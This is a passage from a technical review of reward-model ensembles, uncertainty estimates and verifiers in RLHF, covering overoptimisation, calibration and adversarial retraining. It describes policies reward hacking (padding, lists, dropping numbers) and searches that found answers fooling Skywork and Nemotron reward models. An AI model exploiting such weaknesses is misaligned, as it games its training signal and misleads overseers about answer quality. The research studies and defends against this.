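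At ρ = 0.8, adding members hardly helps. Going from five members to a thousand reduces the variance only from 0.84 to 0.80. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of members, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is 1.19 for five members at this correlation and can never exceed 1.25. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for accuracy. Suppose each member scores the better of two answers one point higher on average, with noise of variance 1, so that it picks the better answer 84 per cent of the time. Averaging five independent members would raise this to 98.7 per cent. At ρ = 0.8, averaging five members raises it only to 86.2 per cent, and no number of members can raise it above 86.8 per cent.

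Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful, because it selects answers whose errors are large. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the best of n answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. For best-of-16, the limit is 2.35 points with one member, 2.16 with five members at ρ = 0.8, and 1.05 with five independent members.

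A developer cannot determine ρ from the members' scores alone. If three members score an answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, its true quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with every member about two points too high. The scores, and anything calculated from them, are the same in both cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tries checking for contradictions instead, since a model that affirms both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But this check misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

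### Agreement on familiar answers, divergence on optimised ones

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how far real reward models differ. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained T5 models five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human comparisons, and those for the third on labels for whether one text follows from another.

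The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest summarisation models selected its highest-scoring summary out of 64, it gave that summary an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summary 2.63 on average, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. The apparent improvement over a random summary was therefore 89 per cent as large when scored by models from the same run and 76 per cent as large when scored by models from other runs, probably because models from the same run shared more of the first model's mistakes. Two models gave their highest score to the same summary 43 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26 per cent if they did not.

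The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further as PPO training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between members, so ensembles should help, and more diverse ensembles should help more. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries from 64 candidates, then compared those summaries with ones from the unoptimised policy. Summaries selected by an ensemble's mean score won 90 per cent of comparisons when the members were pretrained separately and 87.3 per cent when they differed only in fine-tuning, against 85.3 per cent for single models. In dialogue, with 32 candidates, the figures were 81.6, 80.5 and 77.9 per cent.

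Nearly all of this benefit came from averaging. On the summaries, subtracting σ from the mean gave 89.5 and 87.2 per cent, no better than the mean alone. Afrin and Shihab found a similar result when five reward models chose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. Five models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one model, but using the lowest score or penalizing the spread did not measurably improve on the mean.

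PPO was a harder test. The table shows the average score that a larger T5 reward model gave to dialogue policies trained on the mean scores of the smallest reward models.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, separate fine-tuning | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately allowed a weaker KL penalty and limited the damage when the penalty became too weak, but it did not prevent overoptimisation. With larger reward models, the score did not fall for any ensemble pretrained this way.

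These scores may be too high, because the T5 judge was trained on the same data as the ensemble and could share its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with a different judge, PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data. The ensembles again did better than single models, but under PPO the win rates showed more overoptimisation than with the T5 judge.

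### Mistakes that no ensemble caught

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' answers with the human-labelled ones and found five habits that even separate pretraining had not prevented.

In the dialogue comparison data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After PPO on the ensemble's mean score, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Raters had slightly favoured longer summaries with more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the data. News summaries became shorter and lost most of their numbers, since a summary with fewer specifics is less likely to contradict the article.

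Policies trained on a single member developed the same habits, so averaging the members' scores did little to cancel them. Lists are a partial exception, because only three of the five members led their policies to use lists in about 50 per cent of responses. The other two apparently rewarded lists less, so a penalty on the spread of the members' scores might have slowed the increase in lists. The researchers did not test this, because the mean was the only combined score for which they tracked the habits.

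They say this happens because ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy away from that data, to where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way, because these methods also do not measure how far an answer is from the training data.

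An invented example shows why a penalty may not help even when the members extrapolate differently. Suppose the good summaries in the training data were slightly longer, and three members learned from them to give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 characters. Their disagreement grows with length, but their mean score grows about 12 times as fast as the standard deviation, σ. If the developer subtracts one σ, the policy still gains 0.92 points per 100 characters. If the developer instead subtracts half the variance, extra length eventually stops raising the score, but only after 15,000 extra characters.

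### What a larger ensemble can guarantee

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as the number of members k grows, the true quality of the policy's answers approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, the average score an answer would get over infinitely many runs of the reward model's training procedure. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem assumes that each member is an independent run of that procedure, that all scores are bounded, and that the policy reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for the members' mean score.

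As members are added, the ensemble approaches the best policy for r̄ at the chosen β. If the procedure is unbiased, r̄ equals true quality, so this is also the best policy for true quality. If the runs share a bias, r̄ contains it, and adding members does not remove it. This bias, r̄ minus true quality, plays the same role as c in the arithmetic above.

One of the three possible answers in the earlier example had a true quality of −1. If some reward models overrate it and others underrate it, but they give it −1 on average, a large enough ensemble would bring average quality close to 1.92 at β = 0.5. If they give it 4 on average, even an infinite ensemble would result in an average quality of 0.04, below the reference policy's 0.57.

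The theorem explains why ensembles help and where they stop helping, but it is of little use for deciding how many members an ensemble needs. Its upper bound on the gap contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible score. For R = 1, this factor can reach 7.4 at β = 1 and 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. The theorem also covers only the mean score, so it does not show whether penalising the spread would work better.

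### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimisation, although the ensemble's members differed only in fine-tuning. The most likely reason for their better result is the source of the labels. The same gold reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the final policies, so if it overrated lists, a policy that learned to write more of them would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and examined the text that the policies wrote, so they could notice habits that a reward model would have scored highly.

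The label noise was also easier for an ensemble to handle than human bias. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random, which doesn't push the scores in any consistent direction. Human raters, however, can repeatedly favour length or a confident tone, and every member then learns the same preference.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each KL weight, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score over a fixed number of steps. This difference probably matters less, since Coste and colleagues' results held up when training continued for more than three times as long.

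### Making the members more different

Training ensemble members with different seeds does not remove a bias that comes from their shared base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. They then had the models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models favored words about love and friendship.

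With 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing the gap between the Llama and Gemma models took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Ensemble members built on one base model would share its preferences, so those preferences would cause no disagreement among them. Mixing base models would reveal some of these preferences as disagreement, though the evidence so far is mostly about one-word answers.

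Mixing models also has limits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make the same errors more often when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried four evaluators from different model families when training a small Qwen model on school mathematics. They asked each evaluator whether the model's answer was correct, and the reward was the average log probability of "Yes". With this average, one evaluator's low probability already reduces the reward heavily. If three evaluators give 99 per cent and one gives 1 per cent, the reward is −1.16, compared with −0.11 when all four give 90 per cent.

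With four evaluators, the reward was smoother than with one, but accuracy still eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. One of the four was the policy itself, and none had been trained as a reward model, so a purpose-built ensemble might prevent the collapse for longer. With a single evaluator, including the true answer in 1 per cent of the evaluation prompts prevented most of the collapse, which adding three evaluators had not done.

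### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Instead of waiting for the policy to find errors, developers can look for them and retrain the reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Its reward was

first model's score − λ · (second model's score),

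with λ above 1, provided that the first model's score stayed above its average for ordinary answers. Without this extra weight on the second score, the search could settle on good answers that both models liked to different degrees.

The search found adversarial answers for three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model wrongly preferred the adversarial answer in 100 per cent of cases, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron in 83 per cent and its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron in 79 per cent. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron to answers without punctuation.

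Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as with standard RLHF, though in the tests with a gold model their best quality was only slightly higher. The procedure used about three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

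Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models that differed only in their seeds correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on adversarial ones. They conclude that large disagreements are good for finding errors, but that penalising small ones during policy training may mostly add noise.

The method relies on the second model to expose the first one's mistake, so it misses any answer that both overrate. The Nemotron models mostly did not overrate each other's adversarial answers, but this is only partly reassuring. The search against the larger model used the smaller one as the second model, so it had already selected answers that the smaller one scored low.

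Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. They train one policy to write good answers and another, on reversed labels, to write bad ones. At each step, they take the policy's most likely next tokens and favour the one that most lowers the reward model's score for a good answer or most raises it for a bad one. They judge whether an answer should be good by which policy wrote it, so in principle this method can find an error that every member of an ensemble shares. Retraining on these answers made reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspelling and changes of capitalisation. But the policies learn from the same comparisons as the reward model, so a bias in the raters' choices would affect both.

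Accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a poor measure of how much such retraining helps. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the most heavily retrained reward model predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the original. Policies trained on it still did better according to a language-model judge and stayed closer to the reference policy.

### How much diversity is enough

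The number of members needed depends on ρ and on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose s² = 1 and the developer wants to guarantee that best-of-16 overstates quality by no more than one point on average. By the limit above, the variance of the mean score's error must be at most 0.18. That variance never falls below ρ, so adding members can achieve this only if ρ is under 0.18. At ρ = 0.1, the developer needs 12 members. For best-of-1,000, ρ would have to be under about 0.07.

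Real ensembles seem to be far from this. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.56. But they measured errors against another reward model, and noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all members share. If ρ were really 0.2, and each member's error and the other model's noise both had variance 1, each member's error would appear to have variance 2 and each pair a covariance of 1.2, so ρ would appear to be 0.6.

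Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two yardsticks with independent errors, and to multiply one member's deviation from the first by another member's deviation from the second so that the noise averages out. On mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful guarantee, and they estimate that about 100,000 are needed. On open-ended prompts, their two learned yardsticks had a rank correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them did not measure quality. People would have to judge those answers, but two raters may also share a liking for long answers, in which case their errors might not be independent.

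A more direct experiment would compare ensembles of equal size whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed, only in pretraining run, or only in developer and pretraining data. Researchers would train a policy against each ensemble, track habits such as long answers and frequent lists, and have people rate the answers throughout training. An ensemble would be diverse enough for that amount of optimisation if, as a habit grew, σ rose on the answers that showed it before people began to rate them lower.

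## Is the spread a calibrated measure of error?

An ensemble's spread can be too large or too small even when its members make partly different mistakes. Suppose four answers have spreads of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points, while the mean score is typically wrong by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 points on answers like these. The spread ranks the answers correctly by risk but is half as large as the typical error. This mismatch doesn't matter to a developer who wants to send the riskiest answers to raters, and a developer who penalises the spread can compensate with a larger λ. But Thompson sampling uses the spread as the range of plausible rewards, so it would explore too little.

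A model's probabilities can also be calibrated without showing which forecasts are most likely to be wrong. This happens if it gives every favoured answer a 70 per cent chance and is right 70 per cent of the time, because all its forecasts then have the same stated risk of error.

Either property can disappear as the policy changes. If the errors grow from twice the spread to five times during training, a λ chosen at the start becomes too small. Most studies have measured ranking or probabilities on fixed datasets, so they can't detect this change.

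### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort forecasts into bins, compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the predicted outcome occurred, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs of answers:

| Forecast for the favoured answer | Pairs | Average forecast | Favoured answer won | Gap |
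|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. This model is overconfident, especially when its forecasts are high.

A useless model can do better on this measure. If researchers count every pair in both orders, the first answer wins exactly half the time, so a model that always forecasts 50 per cent has an error of zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model in the table, at about 0.22, beats the model that always forecasts 50 per cent, at 0.25.

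*RewardUQ* extends calibration error to upper and lower bounds. A lower bound on the chance of winning counts as wrong only if the answer wins less often than the bound, and an upper bound only if it wins more often. Suppose the lower bounds in the three bins average 45, 66 and 88 per cent, and the upper bounds are all high enough. Only the last lower bound is wrong, by 8 points. With every pair counted in both orders, those 20 cases are a tenth of the total, so the bound error is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. The bound error can therefore be small even when the most confident forecasts are substantially wrong. Bounds of 0 and 100 per cent would have no error, so the bound error is informative only alongside the width of the bounds.

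### The first test on language reward models

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of language reward models in 2022. They fine-tuned small versions of DeepMind's Gopher, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. All the members came from one pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

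An ensemble can forecast well on average without its members disagreeing most where its error is largest. To test whether disagreement tracks error, Gleave and Irving needed the true choice probability for each pair, which a few human labels can't provide. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its forecasts as the truth and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of these data and compared the variance of the members' forecasts with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between its forecast and the true probability.

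The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, the spread explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. The bootstrap made no significant difference.

Even an ideal spread would have a correlation well below 1 with the absolute error, because a prediction with high uncertainty can still be accurate by chance. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the spread always equals their true standard deviation. Suppose also that the spread is log-normally distributed, with about two-thirds of its values within a factor of 1.65 of the median. The correlation between the logarithms of the spread and the absolute error is only 0.41. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest value possible on the same data. But Gleave and Irving also found that the ensemble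 was only slightly more accurate where its members agreed, which supports their view that the uncertainty estimates were poor.

They also used the ensemble to choose training data. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 human comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one it rated most informative, up to 4,096 labels. They tried choosing by the variance of the forecasts, by Thompson sampling, and by how close the average forecast was to 50 per cent. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

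Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several models, or using thousands of members, since the correlation rose with ensemble size. They also note that summarisation is a narrow task, where choosing pairs at random may be hard to beat, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative than those in the dataset.

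### Four constructions compared

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares ensembles of small heads, ensembles of low-rank corrections, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It trains each method on three preference datasets and evaluates it on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The starting models are Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters further trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

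Their main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores don't overlap. With w for the share of pairs predicted correctly, the score is

(confident and right)/[w + 0.2(1 − w)] − (confident and wrong)/[(1 − w) + 0.2w],

where both numerators are shares of all pairs. If a model is right on 80 per cent of pairs, and 40 per cent of all pairs are confident and right while 4 per cent are confident and wrong, it scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

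The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but it scored below the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small heads both rely on a frozen network, and they scored much higher with Skywork models than with ordinary Qwen3 models, where they scored below the low-rank ensembles and dropout, which adjust the network itself. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

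*RewardUQ* examines calibration most closely for two models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Their calibration errors were below 0.1 and their bound errors below 0.01. Across all the models, the paper gives a looser limit of 0.04 for the bound error, and there was a spike in error for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

These errors are low partly because the researchers selected settings that had already met calibration limits on validation data and chose different bounds for different methods. The bounds were two standard deviations from the score for small heads and dropout but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head, so the results don't show that u or σ has the right size by itself.

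The bounds on choice probabilities are also wide, because they combine the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest for the other. Suppose two answers score 1 and 0, each with a σ of 0.5. The bounds put the first answer's chance of being chosen between 27 and 95 per cent. If the two errors were independent, two standard deviations either side of the score difference would give a range of 40 to 92 per cent.

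The constants that members add to their scores can also inflate the spread. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured this with ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions and scored answers on a scale of 1 to 20. In each RewardBench category, the median variance of the preferred answer's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, or a standard deviation of about two points. But on reasoning questions, the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores averaged only 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3.

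*RewardUQ* deliberately did not test any of the estimates inside policy training, to keep their quality separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. The RewardBench answers did not come from a policy trained against these reward models, so good calibration on them is only weak evidence that the estimates would be well calibrated on an optimised policy's answers.

### Intervals from quantiles

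Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the ensemble with a single reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each answer. The model learns from ratings of individual answers and outputs a series of quantiles. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is the value that 90 per cent of ratings should fall below. Training penalises setting this quantile too low nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is lowest at the correct value.

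The quantiles may still be wrong, so Pan and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of intervals. The quantiles divide the rating scale into segments, and each interval is the narrowest run of a given number of neighbouring segments. For each held-out answer, the researchers find the smallest number of segments for which the interval includes the actual rating. To include 90 per cent of ratings with 999 held-out answers, they use the 900th smallest of these numbers for every new answer.

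If new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the intervals include at least 90 per cent of their ratings on average, even if the quantiles are poor. The guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of answer separately, so the intervals could include nearly every rating of short answers and far fewer of long ones. Pan and colleagues prove a result for individual answers only as the calibration data grows without limit and the quantiles become increasingly accurate.

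To compare methods, they measured the mean squared error of each method's predictions on the half of the test answers where that method was most certain.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Quantile method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The quantile method beat the deep ensemble on all three datasets, though on HelpSteer another interval method came close, with 0.396. This comparison tests ranking and accuracy together, so a model with more accurate scores could win without being any better at identifying its own errors. It also doesn't measure how often the intervals included the actual rating.

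Pan and colleagues designed the intervals for use in GRPO, in which one inflated score can count against the other answers to a prompt. In their example, a padded answer wrongly gets a score of 20, which raises the group's average to 9. A good, concise answer with a score of 8 is now below average, so training makes it less probable. Their method would multiply each answer's effect on training by

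S/(S + N),

where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and N is the answer's noise variance, calculated from the width of its interval. If N is three times S, the answer has a quarter of its usual effect.

According to the abstract, this reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports experiments only on fixed datasets and leaves broader evaluation in policy training to future work. The formula also appears to make N four times too large, because it divides the full width of a 90 per cent interval by 1.645, when that width is 3.29 standard deviations for a normal distribution.

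Policy training would undermine the guarantee even if the policy wrote only familiar kinds of answers. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors of known size. An interval extending two standard deviations either side of a randomly chosen score includes the true quality 95 per cent of the time. The same interval around the highest of the 16 scores includes it only 69 per cent of the time, and around the highest of 1,000 scores it almost never does. Real answers differ in quality, so the effect is usually smaller, but intervals that are correct on average can still fail for the high-scoring answers that optimisation selects.

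### When the spread measures disagreement among raters

More data would make the quantiles more accurate, but the intervals would stay wide wherever raters rate the same answer differently. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) explicitly presents an earlier quantile method as a way to model aleatoric uncertainty.

Other reward models output a mean and a variance for each answer. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), training reduces the variance when the model predicts a choice correctly and increases it when the model is wrong. A large variance moves the predicted probability towards 50 per cent, which lowers the loss when labels contradict the mean scores. This may happen because raters differ or because the mean scores are wrong, and the variance doesn't distinguish between these causes. Training doesn't teach the model to output a large variance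 for answers unlike any in the data.

The meaning of the variance also depends on the training loss. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) found that it captures variation among raters under maximum likelihood, which fits the whole distribution of ratings. Under another loss, which draws a score at random from the predicted distribution and squares its distance from the rating t, the average loss is

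(mean − t)² + variance.

The second term always decreases as the variance shrinks, and in practice the model's uncertainty output fell to around 0.01. The paper interprets the remaining uncertainty as a sign of how familiar an answer is to the model. But this loss is lowest when the variance is zero for every answer, so the amount that remains may depend mostly on when training stopped.

Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine models in which each answer's quality is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

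P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the first answer wins 92 per cent of the time. Multiplying all four numbers by ten gives the same forecast, so the comparisons fit an s of 0.5 and an s of 5 equally well.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the low one with probability 84 per cent and the high one with probability 50 per cent. The high threshold is then at the mean and the low threshold is one standard deviation below it, so the mean r is 1 and the standard deviation s is 2.

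In their PPO experiment, models with these labels remained stable, while the ordinary mean-and-variance model soon overoptimised. In best-of-n selection, scoring answers by a low quantile of their model's predicted distribution also selected better answers, so penalising this kind of variance can be useful. However, the extra labels came from a strong reward model or language-model judges, and this additional information may explain much of the improvement.

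An ensemble can also represent disagreement among raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose such an ensemble in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). It is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of members (by weight) that score one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 70 per cent of people prefer a blunt reply, seven of ten equally weighted members should score it higher. The researchers want to train a separate policy on each member, so that the policies reflect the range of people's views.

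A small ensemble can closely approximate the split among raters. If k members each copied the preferences of a randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error for a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. This is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 members would bring it to 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar result, but also that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard. In practice, they train one member at a time to correct the errors of the ensemble so far.

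They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets. Ensembles of two to four reward models usually matched the split among raters better than any single reward model that always gives its whole vote to one answer. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley-Terry model can directly predict a split such as 70 to 30. The ensemble's advantage over such a model is that it provides several distinct reward functions to train policies on.

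The spread of this ensemble doesn't measure ignorance. A standard formula, which *RewardUQ* also gives, splits the variance of a rater's choice into the variance between the members' forecasts, which it counts as epistemic, and the average variance within each forecast, which it counts as aleatoric. In the 70 per cent example, if each vote counts as a forecast of 100 or 0 per cent, the formula gives:

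| | Members' forecasts | Counted as epistemic | Counted as aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble with ample data | ten at 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | seven at 100%, three at 0% | 0.21 | 0 |

Both ensembles correctly represent the raters, but the formula treats the second one's disagreement as a lack of data. If a developer used this spread to choose questions, they would keep asking about pairs on which people differ. Subtracting it from the reward would steer the policy away from contested answers, even those that most people prefer. The members might also all agree about an unfamiliar answer, because pairwise calibration doesn't require them to disagree where data are missing.

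### Testing the spread during optimisation

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a test of this kind on a single judge instead of an ensemble. The judge, their company's 26-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, and then used its probabilities as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. They also used a program to check all 25,600 of the policy's training answers against the known solutions, but did not use the results to train the policy.

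The judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074. Its average probability stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the policy showed no sign of learning to exploit it. In a separate run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 28 per cent, but only 17 per cent of answers were correct. It still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent in the main run. The judge's ranking therefore worsened less than its calibration on the harder problems. Both runs were short, so they don't show what would happen under stronger optimisation.

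To test an ensemble, researchers would freeze it, train a policy against its mean score and sample answers at several KL distances from the reference policy. Perhaps ten people who had not supplied training labels would then choose between each answer and one from the reference policy. The researchers would group the pairs by the spread of the members' forecasts and, in each group, compare the spread with the gap between the average forecast and the raters' split. With ten raters, chance can add as much as 0.025 to the squared gap, and the researchers would have to subtract this contribution. They would also need to examine high-scoring answers separately.

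If the ratio of error to spread stays the same as the policy moves away from its starting point, a fixed penalty weight λ is enough. If the ratio rises but pairs with a larger spread still have larger errors, researchers can still use the spread to choose questions for raters. They should also repeat the test with the penalty applied, because a policy trained on a penalised reward may learn to write answers on which the ensemble members agree but are wrong.

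## Can the spread tell us how far to trust a verifier?

A verifier judges whether an answer is correct or meets a stated criterion. Its verdict on a single answer is true or false, whereas a preference score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. This difference matters most when every candidate is bad. If a policy writes 16 wrong solutions to an equation, best-of-16 with a preference model still returns one of them, but a verifier can reject them all.

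Verifiers make mistakes, so a developer needs to know how likely a verdict is to be right. With that probability, a system can accept answers when the verdict is reliable, and abstain on the doubtful ones or pass them to a stronger judge or a person. These decisions require accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because a system that relies on an overconfident verifier will accept many answers it should have checked.

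### Kinds of verifier

An outcome verifier reads a complete solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Developers usually train it on solutions marked right or wrong. These labels fix the scale of its output, so an ensemble of outcome verifiers doesn't have the arbitrary constants that complicate preference ensembles.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studies a version whose score estimates the chance that a language model continuing from that step will reach the right answer. That chance depends on which model continues, since a strong model can succeed from steps where a weak one would fail. The process reward model is given only the problem and the steps so far, so its score can't account for which model will continue.

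A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to assess an answer. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives the dose in milligrams" or "acknowledges the patient's worry". The judge marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it passes. This works for open-ended tasks that have no known answer, but a pass or fail doesn't show how confident the judge is.

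### From five verdicts to a confidence

Several verifiers together can supply the missing confidence, provided that someone checks how often their agreement is right:

1. Collect verdicts on each answer from several verifiers, and record the mean and spread.
2. Draw a random sample of the policy's current answers and label each one right or wrong. This is the audit.
3. Fit a map from the mean and spread to the observed share of right answers.
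4. Set thresholds for accepting an answer, rejecting it or passing it on.
5. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

The labels have to come from outside the ensemble. Some methods estimate accuracy from agreement alone, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out that they typically assume models err independently given the true label. These methods become unreliable when the models share errors, which is when a developer most needs them.

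In this invented example, five verifiers each approve or reject 1,000 answers, and people label every answer. An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.

| Approvals | Mean | Spread | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 80 | 12 | 15% |
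| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 4% |

The last column is the map from the number of approvals to the share of answers that are right. The thresholds for accepting and rejecting answers depend on the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs as much as 20 human reviews, rejecting a right one costs as much as five, and reviewers are always right. Accepting is then cheaper than reviewing if more than 95 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and rejecting is cheaper if fewer than 20 per cent of the rejected answers are right. The system therefore accepts unanimously approved answers, rejects those with one approval or none, and sends the other 420 to reviewers.

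If an audit of 400 unanimous approvals finds a rate of 96 per cent, that is compatible with a true rate between about 94 and 97.5 per cent. With only 40 approvals, the range would be about 85 to 99 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the threshold is met.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the spread adds nothing to the mean, because the number of approvals determines both. It can add something when verifiers output probabilities. Five verifiers that all give 0.8 have the same mean as four that give 1 and one that gives 0, but their spread is 0 instead of 0.4. A suitable map is then

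P(right) = s(a + b · mean − c · spread),

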